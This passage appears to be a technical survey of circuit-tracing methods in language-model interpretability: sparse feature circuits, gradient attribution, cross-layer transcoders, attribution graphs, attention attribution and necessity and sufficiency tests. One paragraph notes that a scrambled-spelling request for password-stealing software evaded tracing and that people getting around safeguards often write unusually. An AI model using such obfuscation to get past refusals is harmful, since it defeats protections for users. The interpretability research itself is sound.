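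The C-word paths did worse, since removing arbitrary features eliminated "NET" just as completely. There is still some evidence that the first path does what its label suggests. Removing it eliminated nearly all the likely endings and made a full stop the top choice, which didn't happen with the control. Removing the second path mostly replaced some C-words with others. The controls are also weak, because Udell ran only one per path and did not match its features to the path's in how active they were. Removing many random sets of equally active features would have been a better comparison, including for the two paths that passed.

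Two broader tests went badly. In one, Udell removed every feature except the traced ones, because a circuit that fully explained the prediction should produce it without the other features. The output turned to nonsense, and he concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis must be false. The test was harsh, since setting thousands of features to zero puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Many later studies set the excluded parts to their average values instead. Still, the result means that the traced features were not enough on their own.

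Udell also removed the paths while the model processed hundreds of snippets of random web text. He had hoped that removing a path would have no effect where its concept was irrelevant, but the effects looked like random noise. A commenter on the post suggested that interference from superposition could explain this. Udell later wrote that he had not run this test at a suitable scale and that the results get cleaner with more text.

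Even in the successful paths, most links join a feature to another with the same meaning one layer later. Layers only add to the residual stream, so anything written there stays until a later layer cancels it, and SAEs in neighbouring layers may be detecting the same vector. A link between two such features shows that information persisted, but not that the model computed anything with it. Udell described the stream as working memory and said that his method gives the "what" and "where" of the model's processing. Finding the "how" would require examining the layer that wrote the feature. None of his four paths reached back to the input tokens, and he suspected that attention layers had written the features into the stream.

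### Estimating links with gradients

To cover the missing layers, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of Pythia-70M's attention and MLP layers as well as on its residual stream, so a graph could include the places where features are written. They sped up the method by replacing most of the interventions with estimates.

They begin with a number m that summarises the model's choice, for example log P("are") − log P("is"), and two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of a feature a is the change in m when the model runs on the first prompt but a takes the value it has on the second:

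effect(a) = m(first prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(first prompt)

Measuring this directly takes one run per feature. The gradient ∂m/∂a gives an approximation:

effect(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here a_clean is the feature's value on the first prompt. A single backward pass yields the gradients for all features. Ordinary text has no matching second prompt, so a_patch is set to zero, and the formula estimates the effect of removing the feature.

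The approximation assumes that m changes linearly as a feature's activation changes. Udell had tested this for one link in GPT-2 small by gradually weakening a feature, and found the response almost linear apart from one jump. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients, a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two values.

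A link from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d gets a similar score:

link(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u_patch − u_clean)

Read from the right, this is how far u moves, how much that moves d, and how much the movement of d changes the output. The difficulty is that u may affect d by several routes. A feature in the residual stream can reach the next layer's residual stream directly, or by way of the attention or MLP layer in between. The middle factor counts all of these routes together, although the ones that pass through an intermediate feature w already appear in the graph as the links u → w and w → d. To avoid counting them twice, the algorithm replaces the middle factor with

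∂d/∂u − Σ (∂d/∂w)(∂w/∂u), summed over the intermediate features w

Suppose raising u by one unit raises d by 7 in total. If it also raises w by 2, and each unit of w raises d by 3, then 6 of the 7 units come through w and the direct link from u to d accounts for the remaining 1.

Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct enters the graph as an error node. These nodes let the graph account for all of the activation, but nobody can label them. When the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits' performance collapsed.

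On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb. To keep the work manageable, the researchers raised the threshold for including a node in the circuit they annotated and explained, which left 86 nodes that preserved only 21% of the preference. Their explanation of this circuit is quite readable. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a clause such as "that the managers like" and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

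Marks and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary text. They grouped passages on which Pythia-70M behaved similarly and automatically built circuits for thousands of these groups. In one group, the model continues a sequence. For example, it predicts "4" after "A" when "A3" appeared earlier. Based on the circuit, the model seems to combine general features for "the next item" with narrower ones that copy the earlier number. The researchers found many of the circuits useful, but called evaluating them an important open problem.

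"Sparse Feature Circuits" gave the best evidence of practical value by editing a classifier. The classifier had been trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On a set of biographies balanced by gender, it named the right profession 61.9% of the time. The researchers read the 67 features in its circuit and removed the 55 that looked irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. This is good evidence for the feature labels but little evidence for the links between features, because the researchers did not use those links to decide what to remove.

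### Five prompts in GPT-2 small

In July 2025 Udell and his collaborators published an attempt to explain individual forward passes with this algorithm. They were unimpressed by the circuits others had presented as explanations. The features were often relevant, but the links between them didn't seem to add anything, and nobody could have turned the diagrams into pseudocode.

They rebuilt the method for GPT-2 small. In that model the MLP layer's input includes the output of the attention layer just before it, whereas in Pythia the two layers run in parallel, so the correction has to subtract an extra route. They used the loss L to measure the output and scored each feature as f · ∂L/∂f. On "Copyright (C", the new method's strongest result was one of the C-word paths from 2024, which suggested that the method was working.

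They required every node and link in a circuit to contribute to the explanation. They therefore began at the end of the circuit, with the single feature that had the largest estimated effect on the prediction. They argued that if this feature didn't account for the predicted token, adding earlier features couldn't fix the explanation. They labelled each feature by the tokens it promoted in that forward pass.

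| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

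By their strict count, only the parenthesis and "question" features matched the prediction. A more generous count would leave only the code feature as a clear failure. Models often seem to reach an answer by adding up several partial contributions, so no single feature has to determine the token. A feature for surnames that go with Michael is a sensible part of an explanation for "Jordan", and a separate basketball feature could supply the rest. "Again" might well count as a capitalised transition word.

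The links between features are less convincing. For the two features that did match, the researchers looked up the strongest influence from each type of layer feeding into them. For the closing parenthesis, these were a feature for casual exclamations and two features whose meaning the researchers couldn't make out. For "question", they were the same exclamation feature, one of the same unclear features, and another unclear one. Casual exclamations have no obvious connection to either prediction. That the same features turned up for two unrelated tokens suggests that they are active on almost any text, or that the scores are picking up something other than the reasons for the prediction.

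The researchers agreed that removing a clearly labelled path still had sensible effects, and that one could usually find an informative feature somewhere in a graph. But they could not determine why the model wrote those features into the residual stream.

### How much the failure shows

None of the five prompts yielded a full explanation. If the method worked on half of all comparable prompts, five failures would happen about 3% of the time, so the result is decent evidence against the idea that readable circuits "just abound" under this method. But if it worked on a quarter of them, five failures would happen about 24% of the time, so five prompts can't distinguish a method that works that often from one that never works.

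The sentences were also not a random sample. Three are a campaign slogan, a line from Shakespeare and a song lyric, which a model may complete from memory, leaving little intermediate reasoning to find. In two cases the top token had a probability below 10%, so there was hardly one clear prediction to explain. GPT-2 small is also very old and very small by current standards, and it isn't obvious whether larger models should be easier or harder to trace.

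The researchers attributed the problem to fitting each ordinary SAE to a single place in the network, and argued that such local approximations cannot be chained into a full explanation. Nothing in an SAE's training rewards features that connect cleanly to those in the next layer. They concluded that explaining circuits requires approximations that span layers, and pointed to Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders, which had produced a detailed account of how a model adds two-digit numbers.

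This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and the gradients could also be at fault. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared gradient estimates with real interventions in GPT-2 Large. For the outputs of MLP layers, the correlation was only 0.006. It rose to 0.956 with a modified backward pass that treats attention patterns and some other non-linear parts of the network as fixed. If Udell's scores were nearly as noisy, his graphs could have missed the important features. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a larger model, likewise found that training a mask to select features works much better than ranking them by gradient scores.

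Noise may not explain everything, however. The figure of 0.006 is for whole MLP outputs in a larger model, and Marks and colleagues had found gradients mostly reliable for SAE features. When Arora and colleagues tried the modified method on Llama 3.1 8B, it helped slightly with SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all with SAEs on the residual stream. Rerunning the five prompts with real interventions on the top-ranked links would show whether the problem lay in the features or the estimates.

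Units that each belong to a single layer can sometimes be linked into a chain that explains a behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B with 18 neurons and one attention head. The head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, a kind of link missing from Udell's graphs. The circuit is not the complete mechanism, and agreement is a favourable case because researchers know in advance what information has to travel. But neurons are exact parts of the model, while SAE features are approximations, so the trouble with SAE circuits may come more from approximation errors than from working layer by layer.

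Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer features on GPT-2 small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. The cross-layer features were interpretable and took much less labour to find, but they explained the behaviour less cleanly than the neurons did. Some features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and one affected the prediction only when that year ended in 11. Another, among the more influential, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task seems to require. Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might remove such distractors, though the explanation would then no longer come from a single forward pass.

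## How attribution graphs trace the computation behind one prompt

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that trains the features of all layers together, so researchers no longer have to connect separate dictionaries afterwards. For one prompt and one predicted token, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt, through the features active on them, to the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method and test it mainly on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

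### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, predicting its output from its input, so researchers can put it in the layer's place. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x_l is the input to the MLP at layer l and y_l is its output, the CLT computes

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l · x_l)

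ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l · a_k, summed over the layers k from 1 to l

The list a_l holds the activations of the features that read at layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones alone. The matrix W_dec,k→l holds what the features of layer k write at layer l, so the prediction ŷ_l adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

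The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The vector w_i combines everything feature i writes at all layers, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises at first and then levels off at 1, so strengthening a feature that is already strongly active adds little to the penalty, unlike with the older SAE penalty.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes the graphs shorter by letting each feature write to many layers. Most links in Udell's graphs joined a feature to another with the same meaning one layer later, and transcoders trained separately for each layer have the same problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The CLT graph collapsed that path into features at layer 1. The result is much easier to read, but it omits Copenhagen and Denmark features that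 reinforced one another over several layers in the per-layer graph. If the original model uses this reinforcement, the shorter graph misdescribes how it works.

Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Errors of this size can build up when the CLT replaces every MLP layer at once. In the 18-layer model, the full replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded very easy tokens.

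### Making the stand-in exact for one prompt

A replacement model that matches the original model's prediction only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which applies to a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record three things.

- The attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head attends to each earlier position. The local replacement model uses these as fixed numbers.
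- The normalisation denominators. Before each layer, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the size of the whole vector. The local model keeps the recorded values.
- The errors y_l − ŷ_l at every layer and position. The local model adds them back to the CLT's output.

With the errors added, every activation and output score matches the original exactly, but the two models may still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

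Freezing the first two quantities makes the effects between features linear. Once a head's attention weights are constants, doubling a vector at an earlier position doubles what the head copies from it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses an open-source version of the method, explains that the software "detaches" the frozen quantities, treating them as constants when it computes gradients. The only non-linear step left is the threshold at each feature.

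The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors, and the candidate output tokens. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source. The weight w(s→t) measures how much one unit of s changes the input to t, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. The links into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so its link contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.3, the "say Austin" feature receives 3.2. With a threshold of 3, it becomes active, though neither feature's contribution would have been enough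 alone.

Udell and his collaborators had to estimate such effects with gradients through nonlinear layers. In the local replacement model the calculation is exact, but the original model may not respond to changes in the same way.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the next step is to keep those that matter most. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each link and rescales the links into every node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting table of links, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

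B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For instance, if "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which in turn supplies half of the input to the output token, then this path gives "Texas" an influence of 20%, and its other paths add to that. The algorithm drops the nodes and links with little influence on the output. With the default settings this removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a lenient setting left 236 nodes and the default left 55.

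A researcher then labels the remaining features based on the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and groups similar ones into *supernodes*. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter matters here and all three promote the same later features. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

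### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it combines a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, with a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a group they labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promote "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also promote "say Austin" directly.

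They then tested the diagram on the original model by setting one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation.

| Group inhibited | Effect on other groups | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" hardly changes | |
| "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |

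The researchers chose the labels and groups before they measured these effects. They consider changes in the model's answer the best evidence, because their intervention method guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph.

The most informative test swapped one state's features for another's. The researchers traced a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" where "Texas" had been. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, though some of these needed a stronger intervention. A model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have responded this way, so "Texas" is very probably an intermediate variable that later layers use.

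The second step is less clear. One route contributes Texas, another contributes the request for a capital, and the two meet at "say Austin", which looks a little like the "French things" plus "a capital city" shortcut for the champagne prompt. If "say Austin" becomes active only when both inputs are present, the feature itself stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, and calling this a lookup seems fair. If either input is enough, the model is doing something closer to adding up hints. The simplified diagram doesn't show which of these happens, and it doesn't give the relative importance of the two-step and direct routes in a form that a reader can check against the original model.

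Other groups have traced nearly the same sentence in other models. Arora and colleagues picked out six groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that match Anthropic's categories, although the model and the units were different. However, they picked the neurons by hand, already knowing what Anthropic had found.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the prompt in Google's Gemma 2 2B by following the signals that direct attention. At the final word, "is", an MLP layer adds a feature that makes a head in layer 18 attend to geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" from there to the end of the prompt. This suggests that Gemma had already computed the answer at the "Dallas" position, which is possible because "capital" and "state" come earlier in the sentence.

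### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic allows a more thorough check. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all of them instead of guessing its meaning from samples of text.

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku uses several parallel routes to work out the last digit and approximate size of the sum. On one route, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for "the sum ends in 5". Other routes use the approximate size of the two numbers to estimate a sum near 92. Features late in the network combine these results to produce 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

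The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for having them. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose one feature, reading the digits directly, became active for 1+4 and for 2+3. Let p(1) and p(2) be the contributions of the first digit and q(3) and q(4) those of the second. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

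If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also become active for 1+3 or 2+4. The feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network needs an intermediate layer of features for particular pairs, and a feature for the sum can then combine the pairs that add up to it.

The interventions mostly supported this account. Inhibiting the last-digit features for either number suppressed the last-digit route and left the estimate of size mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and kept the original tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, which doesn't fit this interpretation, since the same logic would give 92.

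The addition example also showed that labels can be unreliable. From text samples alone, the researchers had thought that the feature for the pair 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. The complete plot revealed the error, but no such plot exists for a feature about refusing requests or recognising a famous person.

A single graph explains one sum but not the general procedure for addition. A joint review of circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research compares graphs to "execution traces", records of one run of a program. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who introduce the review, say findings such as the addition account can suggest hypotheses that other methods must test. Ameisen and colleagues went somewhat further by studying the weights between all the features active on addition problems. They found that features for "say a number ending in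 5" receive input from pairs such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. Other research has found that models place numbers along a helix and add using trigonometry, but the graphs don't recover that structure. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, and they can break a smooth curve into a long list of separate cases. The lookup table and the helix may well be two descriptions of the same mechanism, in which case the graph gives the less general one.

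### Where frozen attention hides the answer

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but this shows only that the model copied the name. The graph doesn't explain why an attention head attended to "Sally" rather than another word, because the method treats where the head attends as fixed for that prompt.

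The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to the letter B appearing earlier in the prompt. The model used its historical knowledge to direct attention to the right option, so none of that knowledge appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They chose their case studies from behaviours where attention was not central.

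The omission can also distort graphs that look satisfactory. In the graph for the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG", even though the model must account for the N already there. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where heads attend.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of attention. A head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions. If x_q is the residual stream at the position that is looking (the query) and x_k the stream at the position under consideration (the key), the score is

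score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where W_QK is a matrix that belongs to the head. An SAE can write each stream as a sum of features, x_q = Σ a_i v_i and x_k = Σ b_j u_j, plus a constant offset and an error. Multiplying out gives

score = Σ a_i b_j (v_iᵀ · W_QK · u_j), summed over all pairs i and j, plus terms with offsets and errors

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and a researcher can list the pairs by size. Since a link in the graph may pass through many heads, the method also computes a *head loading*, the amount that each head contributes to the link:

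a_s a_t (v_tᵀ · O_h · V_h · v_s) · attention_h(s→t)

Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, V_h and O_h are the matrices that determine what head h copies, and the last factor is how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's. The head loadings show which heads matter for a link, and the pairs of features then explain where those heads attend.

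For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as such a name by matching a "first name" feature with a feature for a preceding title. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the later heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because of self-repair by later heads.

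The multiple-choice question also became easier to understand. The relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features at option B, 1945, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features at B and adding them at A or C moved the model's answer to that option. How the model recognised 1945 as correct remains largely unexplained, because the inputs to those features are error nodes.

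Kamath and colleagues traced how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits it and another set when the colour doesn't, and the outputs of these heads lead to "Yes" or "No". Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18+5=23. Tracing was useful here because a person would probably have guessed that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the question, and Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of that.

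The method leaves several things out.

- A head's attention depends on competition. The softmax function turns scores into shares, so a head may attend to a word because every other word scored lower. The pairs explain each score, but a researcher still has to search by hand for the features that kept attention away from other positions.
- Word order affects attention, and the case studies ignored it. If a text names two aunts, the model would need to use position to pick the more recent one.
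- Many pairs contribute at once. The diagrams show the few that are easiest to interpret.
- To keep track of individual heads, the researchers replaced the CLT with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. This prevents long chains of heads from mixing, but the links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only close to the prompt in question.

The last of these uses a separate SAE at each layer and connects them with gradients, a design that Udell's group had found inadequate in GPT-2 small. Kamath and colleagues preferred it because the alternatives they tried accumulated more error from layer to layer. At that point, explaining MLP layers well required different kinds of features from explaining attention well.

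Two other approaches change the parts researchers have to explain. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, added a trained, interpretable replacement for attention alongside the transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Researchers then needed, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and about 16 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attention behind a link. However, those graphs explain the retrained model, so they are less useful for finding out why an existing model behaved as it did.

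### Errors, missing features and the analyst's choices

Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the prompt. The CLT had seen little text of this kind in training. This failure matters for safety because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write in unusual ways.

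Two scores measure the gap. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error. On one sample prompt, a CLT graph for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37 because the paths are longer and the unexplained shares compound along them.

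Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about a person it knows nothing about, researchers have to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. Researchers can find some of these inactive features by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, but this requires a hypothesis about what to compare.

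Grouping features by hand also requires judgement. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that meant "say 'during'" by writing twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the dictionary grew. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore be a category the analyst made by combining several narrower features.

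Automatic labels for a version of the Dallas prompt give some idea of what goes into such boxes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to describe each feature. The active features included the expected "Texas (state)" and "say capital city", but also one for "capital" in the financial sense and one that promotes the word "governor". An analyst could reasonably put the financial feature in the "capital" group, since it responds to the word, or leave it out as irrelevant. *ADAG* (2026), which groups features automatically, produced clusters for the Austin case with names such as "Atlanta Georgia capital" and "Tallahassee Florida capital". These clusters are harder to fit into a two-step explanation than the few boxes in Anthropic's diagram.

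*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the work of grouping nodes into supernodes. Automatic methods at least apply the same rule to every graph. In Anthropic's case studies, the researchers chose the parts they considered most noteworthy for the final diagram, and deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour those parts account for. The completeness and replacement scores apply to the larger graph from which the diagram was made.

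### Which models researchers can trace

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and a website hosted by Neuronpedia where anyone can enter a prompt and explore its graph. The first models available were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. By August, according to the joint review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. Several groups had also reimplemented the method. Their graphs generally made sense but again had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret.

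The main requirement is a set of trained transcoders, which are expensive to make. Google DeepMind (2025) helped by releasing transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, reported that the library could work with any model in the widely used Transformers format once someone had written a simple mapping for it. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists these ready-made options:

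| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Per-layer |

The January version also corrected a mistake found by Decode Research, which maintains the library. The library had been overstating the error nodes for transcoders with a skip connection, an extra linear path from input to output. As a result, some earlier graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made the unexplained part of the computation look larger than it was.

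The most recent public cross-layer transcoder is ByteDance's for Qwen3-8B, described in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget, keeping the 360 features with the largest total output for each token, whichever of the model's 36 layers they are in. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 features each, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. On 100 held-out prompts, the transcoder's replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had the same number of features and 0.589 for a JumpReLU version.

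The advantage over JumpReLU may depend on tuning. In the ByteDance comparison, 41% of the JumpReLU features had stopped activating. The joint review found that JumpReLU worked best for the review's own CLTs if tuned carefully.

Even in the best version, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at an error node. The choice of prompts also favours the method, because Zhuo and colleagues left out any prompt whose next token had already appeared in the text. This excluded cases like "Aunt Sally", in which attention copies an earlier word. The reconstruction left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained on average, and more than a third in the middle layers that were hardest to reconstruct. The graphs may therefore be least complete in the layers of most interest, since intermediate concepts such as "spider" tend to appear in middle layers.

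Enlarging the dictionary reduces the unexplained variance slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that this variance is proportional to the number of features raised to the power −0.16, so doubling the dictionary reduces it by about 11%. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. The number of decoder weights also grows with the square of the number of layers, so deep models need especially large amounts of compute and memory.

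It is also uncertain how much transcoders add to what neurons already provide. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many features in 13 open transcoders are close copies of single neurons. These copies account for about half or more of all feature activity in late layers. They reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start, but the other features vary much more. The strongest neurons, followed by one trained linear correction, also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

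Transcoders still did clearly better than neurons on specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. A graph that depends on such a feature may be easier to read than a graph of neurons, but a second training run might not produce the same feature. Before relying on a particular node, a researcher could train the transcoder twice and check whether a similar node appears in both graphs.

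## How a proposed circuit is tested against the model

A circuit diagram implies that certain parts of the model produce a behaviour and that the rest contributes little, which researchers can test by experiment. Many of the standard tests date from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI.

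GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does something similar. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before. Inhibition heads carry this information to the last word, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

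### Removing the circuit, or everything else

Let F be the amount by which the score for the right name exceeds the score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else removed, and M∖C is the model with only the circuit removed. The two basic tests, as defined in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, are

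necessity = 1 − F(M∖C) / F(M)

sufficiency = F(C) / F(M)

Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears without the circuit. Sufficiency, which many papers call faithfulness, is the share that the circuit produces on its own. For the IOI task, the whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit alone scored 3.10, so its sufficiency was 87%. This figure covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place. The model can't do the task if every MLP layer after the first is missing.

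Both formulas depend on what "removing" a part means, because later layers still need some input in its place. The simplest choice is to set the part's output to zero, as Udell did in his failed sufficiency test. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the part's average output.

Wang and colleagues used averages instead. An average over reference texts keeps what the texts have in common and removes what varies between them, so the choice of texts determines what the test removes. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. If they had used IOI sentences, in which one name always appears twice, the average would have kept the information that a name was repeated, and the test would have missed part of the mechanism.

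Another option is to take the replacement values from a single altered prompt. If that prompt has the opposite answer, replacing everything doesn't bring the score to zero but reverses it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore measure from F(∅), the score that remains when every candidate part has its replacement value:

necessity = (F(M) − F(M∖C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

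sufficiency = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the model scores 4, full replacement brings it to −4, and the circuit alone scores 0. The simple ratio gives a sufficiency of 0%, although the circuit has recovered half of the difference. The corrected formula gives 50%.

We may learn little about a task from a necessary circuit if the model uses the same heads for almost everything it does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure how much removing the circuit harms the task being studied, then subtract the average harm to other tasks, such as addition and subject-verb agreement. Removing a ten-head IOI circuit from GPT-2 small did some harm to other tasks.

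### Parts that cover for one another

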